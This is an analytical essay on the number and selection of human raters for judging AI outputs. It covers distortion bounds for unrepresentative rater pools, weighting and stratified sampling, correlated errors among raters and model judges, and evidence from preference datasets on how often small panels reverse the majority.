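Call everyone who could end up on a panel the pool, and let q be the share of the population outside it. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if an option has distortion ℓ for the people in the pool, its distortion for the whole population is at most

ℓ + (q/(1 − q))(ℓ + 1)

This proof is a little shorter than theirs. Let x be the chosen option, y any other option, and D the distance between them. Let S be an option's total cost to the pool and U its total cost to everyone outside the pool.

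1. By assumption, S(x) ≤ ℓS(y).
2. Each person in the pool has D ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y). Adding this up over all (1 − q)n of them gives (1 − q)nD ≤ S(x) + S(y) ≤ (ℓ + 1)S(y).
3. Nobody outside the pool has a cost for x more than D above their cost for y, so U(x) ≤ U(y) + qnD.
4. Together, these give SC(x) ≤ ℓS(y) + U(y) + (q/(1 − q))(ℓ + 1)S(y).

Since ℓ is at least 1, the right-hand side is at most the bound times the social cost of y, S(y) + U(y). The proof only adds up costs, so ℓ can be the expected distortion within the pool when the panel is drawn at random from that pool.

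| Share out of reach (q) | Pool's best option (ℓ = 1) | Panel with ℓ = 1.1 | Best deterministic rule for rankings (ℓ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.21 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 80% | 9 | 9.5 | 19 |

Enlarging the panel can only move a developer from the third column to the second. The figures for ℓ = 1 are also the best possible. Suppose everyone in the pool is halfway between x and y, but very slightly closer to x, while everyone outside the pool is exactly at y. Every panel from this pool chooses x, whatever its size. If the pool is half the population and x and y are 1 apart, the population's average distance is 0.75 to x and 0.25 to y, so the ratio is 3. One rater drawn uniformly from the entire population guarantees an expected distortion just below 3, so in the worst case unlimited raters from half the population do no better than that one rater.

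Most people would probably never sign up to rate AI outputs for money, but q only needs to include those whose tastes the pool doesn't reflect. If the other people outside the pool have tastes distributed like those of the people inside, the pool's best option is also the best one for both groups together. If the people whose tastes aren't reflected are 20% of the population, the bound is 1.5, even if hardly anyone would take the job. If q had to include everyone who wouldn't sign up, and that were 95% of the population, the bound would be 39, which is useless. Nobody can tell from the pool's answers alone whether people outside it have similar tastes.

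### Who rates AI outputs?

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six language model families from five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The early projects that described their raters typically hired only 30 to 40 people, the vast majority of them under 35 and highly educated. One project's raters lived in the United States, and most of another's lived there or in Southeast Asia. Chalkidis found no such details for recent projects.

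Some developers also tested candidates on how well they agreed with the development team's own ratings. This selects raters by their opinions, so a pool with the right mix of ages and nationalities could still lean towards the developers' tastes.

Whether that is a fault depends on whose preferences the feedback should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that if raters stand in for the designers, we should expect the pool to resemble them. If raters have some authority of their own, they are more like a "mini-legislature", and choosing them at random from the community also matters for fairness.

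The same pool of raters can suit one population and not another. In *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40. The paper presents this as an advantage because such people know current fashion trends. It would be a disadvantage for a developer who wanted to please the general public.

Newer datasets have larger and more varied rater pools. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Its subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 people but don't match the countries' populations on education or region. For a separate survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people who did match on both.

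Public websites that compare chatbots have the opposite problem, since anyone can take part but nobody knows who did. The French government runs one called compar:IA. According to *compar:IA* (2026), it doesn't ask visitors for their age, profession or education, partly to protect their privacy, so researchers can't weight the votes to match the French population. Visitors are also reluctant to enter confidential questions because the site may publish them, so it collects few questions about areas such as law and healthcare.

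Developers can also change the pool after recruitment by removing raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This probably improved the data if those raters were answering carelessly, but if they had real but unstable opinions, it left people like them out of the pool. Both could be true of the same dataset, and the flips alone don't show which matters more.

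### What can weighting and quotas correct?

Weighting works when the pool includes some members of a group, but too few. Suppose half the population is outside the 18–40 age range but, as in *HPSv3*, only 11% of raters are. Suppose also that everyone outside that range is located at y, and everyone else is 44% of the way from x to y. The raters' average distance to each option is then about 0.5, so the pool may choose x. The population's average distance is about 0.72 to x and 0.28 to y, a ratio of about 2.56.

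More generally, suppose a group makes up a share g of the population but only a share p of the pool, while everyone else has the correct relative share. The distortion of the pool's choice is then at most

1 + 2(g − p)/(1 − g)

The choice can be this bad whenever the group makes up at most half of the pool. This result extends the missing-voter bound and is not in the papers. It gives the earlier result for ℓ = 1 when p = 0, and it gives 1 when p = g.

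In the example, correct weights would count each rater outside the age range about 4.5 times and every other rater about 0.56 times. The weighted pool would choose y. Weighting reduces precision, because a few people's answers count for a lot. If opinions vary equally within the two age groups, the average from 1,000 weighted raters is as precise as the average from about 390 raters split equally between the groups.

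Weighting assumes that the raters from a group are typical of it. If they aren't, weighting can make the choice worse. Suppose half the population is aged 18 to 40, and 45% of them prefer output a to output b, whether or not they do rating work. In the other half, one person in ten would do rating work. Output a is preferred by 60% of these potential raters and 40% of the others in that half.

| How the votes are counted | Share preferring a | Winner |
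|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 43.5% | b |
| Unweighted pool, 11% from outside the age range | 46.7% | b |
| Pool weighted to match the population's ages | 52.5% | a |

The unweighted vote happens to get the right answer, and weighting the raters by age reverses it. Weighting by more characteristics, such as education, might fix the problem, but only if they explain why some people take the job and others don't. No weighting can correct for a group that has nobody in the pool.

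Weighting the raters may also make little difference. The 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* lived mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, because those were the raters available. Their tendency to choose actions that showed a given trait, such as assertiveness or empathy, was similar across all the demographic groups the researchers recorded, so reweighting those groups would hardly change the overall rates. This is weaker evidence about people in other countries, and groups with the same average tendency could still disagree about particular cases.

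Stratified sampling fixes how many raters come from each group, then draws them at random within the group. This removes the error from drawing too many people from one group by chance, but that is often a small part of the total sampling error. If 70% of one half of the population and 40% of the other half prefer output a, about 91 raters split evenly between the halves estimate the overall vote as precisely as 100 uniformly drawn raters. Stratifying helps much more when the groups disagree sharply. With 90% and 20%, about 51 stratified raters are enough.

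Quotas filled with volunteers have the same weakness as weighting, because the people within each group are not drawn at random. Brustle and colleagues leave open how demographic quotas affect the number of people a panel needs.

### One panel or many?

Suppose developers have N prompts, each with its own list of outputs. Theorem 4 of Caragiannis and colleagues applies to each prompt separately, whether developers draw a fresh panel for every prompt or reuse one panel for all of them. As with the yes-or-no questions earlier, the expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs for each prompt, so it is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible total.

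The distribution of errors differs. Suppose the same 60% of the population disagrees with the same 40% on each of 1,000 prompts, and panels of 11 raters decide by majority vote. A panel has a 25% chance of drawing most of its members from the 40%.

| Arrangement | People needed | Prompts decided wrongly on average | Chance that more than half go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh panel for each prompt | 11,000 | 247 | Practically zero |
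| Ten panels with 100 prompts each | 110 | 247 | 2% |
| One panel for all prompts | 11 | 247 | 25% |

All three arrangements require 11,000 judgements and have the same expected distortion. But with one panel, either all 1,000 decisions go the majority's way or none do. A developer who trains one chatbot on the answers gets one draw from this lottery, so the average over possible panels is little comfort. Spreading the work over ten panels removes most of the risk and needs far fewer people than a fresh panel for every prompt. (These figures are not in the papers.)

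The guarantee also requires that the prompts and outputs not depend on who is on the panel. Training often breaks this condition, since developers may train a model on a panel's answers and then show its new outputs to the same panel. Those outputs may suit the panel's peculiarities, similar to the worst-case examples in which every possible panel has an option that only its members like. Drawing a new panel for each round of training avoids this.

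Chalkidis notes that in most early projects the raters wrote the prompts themselves. In PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless (HH) dataset, only one person judged each prompt. A rater who also wrote the prompt is not a random draw from the people who might ask the same thing. Prompts written by young graduates may also leave out what other users want to know, and a later panel cannot correct that by judging the same prompts.

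### A guarantee for every prompt at once

A panel can do well in expectation on each prompt and still choose badly on some of them. To keep all N choices close to optimal at once, the panel has to avoid mistakes on about mN options instead of m. In the proof of Theorem 4, the chance of choosing each bad option is small enough that the m possible losses together add at most ε/2. Replacing m with mN in the panel size gives the same bound for the losses on all the prompts together, so the expected value of the worst ratio among the N prompts is at most 1 + ε. This takes on the order of ε⁻² ln(mN/ε) raters per prompt. The argument works for both fresh and reused panels, because adding up the chances of different mistakes doesn't require the mistakes to be independent.

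The next table uses the sharper inequality from the earlier section on the main theorem. It shows how many raters are enough for a 99% chance that no prompt's choice is more than ε worse than the best of its five options. (The calculation is not in the papers.)

| Prompts (N) | Raters per prompt, ε = 0.5 | Raters per prompt, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | 5,280 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 11,400 |
| 1 million | 971 | 17,500 |

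Going from one prompt to a million only about triples the number of raters needed per prompt. With 294 raters for each of 1,000 prompts, the bound allows up to ten bad choices on average. Slightly more than doubling the number of raters per prompt gives a 99% chance of making no bad choices.

Brustle and colleagues published a similar result, with an additive error instead of a ratio. They prove that on the order of ε⁻²(ln L + ln(1/δ)) uniformly drawn people suffice to represent the population on L numerical characteristics at once, with probability 1 − δ. If we treat each person's score for each output as one characteristic, L equals mN.

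The workload is a much greater obstacle than the logarithm. If the same 632 raters judged 1,000 prompts, each would have to give five scores per prompt, or 5,000 in total. With a million prompts, each rater would have to give five million. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. YouGov's survey divided the work by showing each participant a random 20 of the 60 prompts. With 15,000 participants, each prompt got about 5,000 answers, although these were choices among four replies and not numerical costs.

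### When errors are correlated

A thousand answers from one person tell us less about the population than one answer from each of a thousand people. Survey researchers describe the difference with an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average. Suppose k answers have errors with the same variance, and any two errors have correlation φ. The variance of their average is then 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if the errors were independent, so the effective sample size is

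k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 answers are worth about 17 independent ones, and adding more answers can never raise that above 20.

When a uniformly sampled panel judges a single prompt, its members' deviations from the population's average have a slight negative correlation, because nobody can sit on the panel twice. Positive correlations appear when recruiters hire friends or colleagues together, when all the raters follow the same misleading instructions, or when developers pool many answers from the same people.

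The table applies the formula to three datasets that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares. The last column assumes, only for illustration, that two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 and that every rater gave the same number of answers.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 2,300 |
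| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 55,700 |

PRISM has a sixth as many comparisons as HH but an effective number more than six times as large. This matters for questions about people's general tendencies, such as how much the population likes long replies. Many answers per rater are still useful for other purposes, such as learning how strongly each person feels, but on a fixed budget they mean fewer raters.

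### Nine model judges and about two votes

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and may combine several in the hope that their errors cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. Three of the tests were reasoning tasks with 100 human answers per item. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. On 1,000 items from the MNLI task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of votes was therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18.

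SNLI uses the same kind of question as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the better of two explanations. In RewardBench, it is to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the benchmark provides the correct answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted panel accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
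| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Five judges had 1.96 effective votes, and at this correlation no number of judges could exceed 2.6. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority on another.

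Part of the correlation arises because some items are harder than others. For example, Kohli estimated that ten human answers per item had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, even though they were drawn at random from the available answers. But difficulty doesn't explain most of the models' correlation. When Kohli shuffled the judges' errors among MNLI items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures may not hold for the newest models.

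A panel of models with an effective sample size of two may still be worse than two random people. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, but the models may share a bias that averaging doesn't reduce. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models from two families with human moderators on four datasets of potentially harmful posts. All four models diverged from the same demographic groups. For those groups, using a panel of such models would be much like using a human pool that leaves them out.

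Instructing a model to answer as a member of a missing group doesn't reliably make up for that group's absence either. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested such instructions on three English-language tasks. The instructions brought the models' judgements closer to those of groups the models already matched well, but further from those of the other groups. The paper advises against using them instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned.

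## What do data with many raters per item show?

When many people judge the same AI outputs, they often split, and a panel of three can then easily pick a different winner than a larger group would. The data rarely show how much worse the panel's choice is for the whole group, because most datasets record votes but not how bad each output is for each rater. The one experiment here that measured the distortion of random panels used survey respondents as the options instead of AI outputs.

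### Panels of survey respondents

Caragiannis and colleagues compared uniform sampling with Fair Greedy Capture, the lottery that gives every large group of similar people its share of seats. They used 32,561 records from a 1994 US population survey and 2,498 Austrian respondents to the 2018 European Social Survey.

They built the distances from personal attributes, which in the US data were sex, race, type of employer, marital status and education. Two people who differ on a categorical attribute such as sex are 1 apart on it. For a numerical attribute, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the largest possible difference. They gave each attribute a random weight between 0 and 1 and used the weighted sum as the distance between the two people.

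The respondents also served as the options. The researchers took a panel's choice to be the respondent with the smallest total distance from its members, and compared that respondent's social cost with the lowest of any respondent. They drew ten sets of weights and 50 panels for each set.

As panels grow from 1 to 40 people, the average ratio under uniform sampling falls quickly towards 1, especially in the Austrian data. Fair Greedy Capture does about as well as uniform sampling with one or two people and better with more. The two methods differ more in how widely the ratio varies across individual panels than in its average. As panels grow, Fair Greedy Capture's ratios become consistently low, while uniform sampling still produces some very bad panels, especially in the US data.

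Caragiannis and colleagues trace those bad panels to a cluster of respondents with identical attributes, who make up about 8.3% of the US sample. A uniform panel may include too few of them. With 40 seats, Fair Greedy Capture always includes at least three people from this cluster, whereas a uniform panel has fewer than three about 34% of the time (a calculation that is not in the paper).

These results are far better than we would expect from the main theorem. For 32,561 options and ε = 0.1, the theorem's printed constant gives a required sample of about 22,000 people. Without an adjustment for the small population, the corrected proof requires about 88,000, which is more people than the survey has.

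One reason for the gap is that the options are as densely packed as the people. Suppose people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and every position is an option. The best option is the midpoint, at an average distance of 1/4, and an option at x has an average distance of 1/4 + (x − 1/2)². A panel with an odd number of members, k, chooses the position of its middle member, and the expected ratio works out at

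1 + 1/(k + 2)

That is 1.33 for one person, 1.09 for nine and 1.02 for 39. This example is not in the paper. A panel that misses the best option here usually picks a nearby option that is almost as good. A shortlist of two or five chatbot replies may not contain one.

Caragiannis and colleagues attribute the slower improvement in the US data to its larger number of options, 32,561 compared with 2,498. This may be part of the reason, but the logarithm of the number of options is only a third larger, and about 2,700 of the US options are copies of one another. The two surveys also differ in how people cluster.

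The experiment can't show how well panels choose among AI outputs, because nobody in either survey rated an output or said how much they would dislike being represented by another respondent. The distances were an assumption, and the random weights only varied that assumption. The design also favours Fair Greedy Capture, which picked its panels using the same distances that were later used to evaluate them. A developer who guessed people's tastes from their demographics would have worse information.

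### How many people judge each AI output?

Three to five ratings per item is standard practice, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), for example, had three people compare each pair of AI agents' transcripts and treated the majority's choice as correct. HelpSteer3, a preference dataset for training, also has about three annotators per item.

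A few datasets have more raters per item. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes it as the first preference dataset with such overlap. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per item for *Artificial Hivemind*. The largest panels judged safety, as in DICES-350, where 123 people each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations.

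The sharper calculation for the main theorem gave a requirement of 175 raters for two options at ε = 0.1, and 120 for five options at ε = 0.5. Of these datasets, only DICES-350 has more than 120 raters per item, and its raters judged whether conversations were safe rather than choosing among replies.

Some evaluators work out the number of raters from how well people agree. If one rater's score has reliability r, meaning that a share r of the variation in scores reflects real differences between items, then the average of k raters has reliability

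kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, applies this formula with a target of 0.75. It uses 12 raters per drawing in case its pilot study overestimated agreement. Two evaluations of health advice had only three experts rate each reply: *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on mental health.

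| What people judged | Reliability of one rater | Raters per item | Reliability of their average | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI drawings | 0.32 | 12 | 0.85 | 7 |
| Mental-health replies, all criteria | 0.27 | 3 | 0.52 | 9 |
| Chatbot's diabetes advice, overall quality | 0.15 | 3 | 0.35 | 17 |
| Mental-health replies, boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3 | 0.22 | 32 |

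(The last column, the 0.32 and the 0.52 come from applying the formula to the published figures.)

Low reliability can occur even when the loss is small. If all of a chatbot's answers about diabetes were equally good, experts would agree little on how to rank them, but choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. Low reliability can also come from deep disagreement. The mental-health experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and they disagreed systematically, because they had different views of what an AI should do for a person in distress. Adding experts would give a more precise estimate of the average view but wouldn't reduce the disagreement.

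### What happens when 25 people judge the same reply?

Jiang and colleagues had 2,296 people judge replies to 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of replies. In each comparison, they could call one reply much better or slightly better, or call the two similar.

Raters often disagreed. On some pairs, their votes were spread almost evenly over all five possible answers. This is partly because the researchers looked for requests with many good answers. Raters would presumably disagree less often about answers to arithmetic questions.

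The study also tested six reward models. Across all 750 rated replies, the correlation between a model's score and the average human rating was 0.33 on average, and the best model reached 0.46. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship.) On replies that divided people, the result depends on how one measures division:

- For the 60 replies whose ratings were most evenly spread over the scale, the average correlation fell to 0.175.
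- For the 60 replies with the fewest raters giving the most common score, it was 0.322, almost the same as for the full set.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models match people less well where people disagree. The first measure supports this, but the second hardly does. With 60 replies, a correlation is uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction. We should also expect some drop even if a model is equally accurate everywhere, because a reply with widely spread ratings can't average close to 1 or 5. The disputed replies therefore have similar averages and are harder to put in order.

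The same problem affects replies of similar quality. Among the 40% of replies with the most similar ratings, the correlation was 0.30 when the replies were selected separately for each request, but only 0.10 when they were selected from all requests together.

When a developer uses a reward model to fill in missing judgements, mistakes in ranking replies with nearly equal average ratings add little to the social cost, but they still determine which people get the reply they like. If half the raters love one reply and half love another, the averages are the same, and a reward model that scores one slightly higher will disappoint the same half every time.

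### More raters or more items?

With a fixed budget, a developer can have many people judge a few items or a few people judge many items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

Simple statistics explain this result. Suppose a developer wants to know a system's average score and can afford B ratings, with K different raters for each item. Let V be the variance between items and W the variance between raters on the same item. The variance of the estimated average is

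(KV + W) / B

which is lowest at K = 1. A second opinion on an old item removes only rater noise, while a first opinion on a new item also reduces the luck of which items were in the test.

Later work found the opposite for other goals. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same total over more items.

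Pandita and colleagues repeated such comparisons by resampling real raters and items. They simulated one model whose answers varied just as people's do and another with 30% of its answers changed at random, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably distinguished the two. In DICES-350, a test that compared only the most common answer for each conversation needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 people per conversation. A test that compared the full distribution of answers needed 1,000 and worked best with 100 people on each of ten conversations. On a dataset of toxic comments, however, the first kind of test worked best with one rater per comment.

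They also found that ignoring who gave each rating makes results look too certain. The toxic comments came in batches of 20, and the same people judged every comment in a batch. When the resampling kept these batches together, the first test needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

The number of raters needed also depends on what a model has to learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), which used a set of 990 chatbot conversations, one measure of how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers was 90% saturated with three annotators per conversation. Other measures need more annotators. Few raters per item can be enough for a model because it learns from many items at once.

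We can learn little about how a panel would choose the best reply to a single prompt from a dataset with a million comparisons but only one rater for each.

### How often does a small panel reverse the majority?

*DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) reports vote counts that allow an exact answer for very small panels. Five people compared 135 pairs of AI-written drama scripts. They were unanimous on 81 pairs, split four to one on 33, and three to two on 21.

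If we draw three of the five at random, the panel can reverse a three-to-two majority only by including both members of the minority. That happens in three of the ten possible panels. It can never reverse a four-to-one majority, because one dissenter can't outvote two others. Averaged over all 135 pairs, a panel of three reverses the majority 4.7% of the time and a single rater does so 11.1% of the time. (The averages are not in the paper.)

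Zhang and Su call four out of five the smallest stable margin, but it is stable only within that group of five. If 60% of a large population prefers one script, five randomly chosen people will favor the other by at least four to one about 9% of the time. So a four-to-one vote can favor the less popular script even though any three of those five people would reach the same majority.

Narrow votes also affect rankings of AI systems. *STABLEVAL* (2026) shows that if the majority on even one item depends on a single vote, dropping some raters at random can change which system comes out ahead. This requires the systems' overall scores to be close enough for one item to change their order.

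Assessing panels of 25 raters requires vote shares from a larger group. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports these shares for pairs of chatbots that received at least 200 clear preferences on Chatbot Arena. In the median pair, the more popular chatbot won 82.1% of the votes. Its share was at most 69.0% in a quarter of the pairs and at most 58.2% in a tenth.

The next table treats these shares as if they were a large population's votes on two outputs, and shows how often a random panel's majority would go the other way. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

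| Share preferring the more popular output | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.2% | 38% | 35% | 20% |
| 69.0% | 23% | 18% | 2% |
| 82.1% | 8% | 4% | 0.01% |

Three raters are fairly reliable when four out of five people agree, but not when the vote is close. If the population splits 58–42, even a sample of 25 raters will favour the less popular output one time in five. Lee calculates that an evaluator needs about 395 judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting a margin that small with a standard significance test.

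The shares are only a rough guide to single outputs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so a share of 58.2% reflects differences between prompts as well as between people. Nearly everyone might prefer the same reply to any given prompt, with the preferred chatbot changing from prompt to prompt. Lee also notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so close contests may be more common than these figures suggest. In other data the paper examines, 14% of image comparisons and 41% of code comparisons had shares between 40% and 60%.

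### Why a reversal rate isn't distortion

A reversal rate is how often the panel and the population disagree. Distortion also depends on how much people lose when that happens, and on whether the majority's choice was the better one.

Take the 58.2% split again. In one population, everybody sits exactly on the output they prefer. In another, the majority sits halfway between the two outputs and barely prefers its choice, while the minority sits exactly on the other output. The votes are identical. (These figures are not in the papers.)

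| Raters | Chance of reversing the majority | Average ratio if everyone sits on their favourite | Average ratio if the majority barely cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 1.15 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 35% | 1.14 | 1.94 |
| 25 | 20% | 1.08 | 2.15 |

In the first population, a lower reversal rate means a better outcome. In the second, the minority's output has the lower social cost, so each reversal improves the outcome and larger panels do worse. In a possible third population, everyone has a cost of 1 for their favourite output and 1.01 for the other, so the ratio stays below 1.01 however often the panel reverses the majority.

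With more than two outputs, even the pairwise votes of a whole population can fail to show how it is divided. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare two populations. In the first, all six rankings of a, b and c are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pairwise vote is tied in both. Asking people for their favourite separates the two populations, since a third of the first picks b and nobody in the second does. But people's favourites don't show how much they dislike the other two.

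None of these studies measured the metric distortion of a panel's choice among AI outputs. The evidence that small panels do well in practice comes from the survey experiment, which used assumed distances, and the data on AI outputs cover agreement and votes.

The ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected come closest to what a direct test would need, because 25 people scored each of 15 replies to the same request. A researcher could use three ratings per reply to pick the reply with the highest average, then use that reply's other 22 ratings to score it. The two sets of ratings need to be separate because a reply can win partly by luck, which would make its average from the first three ratings too high.

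This would measure the loss in rating points, but the ratio would still depend on the cost assigned to a rating of 5. If the best reply averages 4.5 and the panel's choice averages 4.0, the ratio is 2 when that cost is 0 and 1.33 when it is 1.
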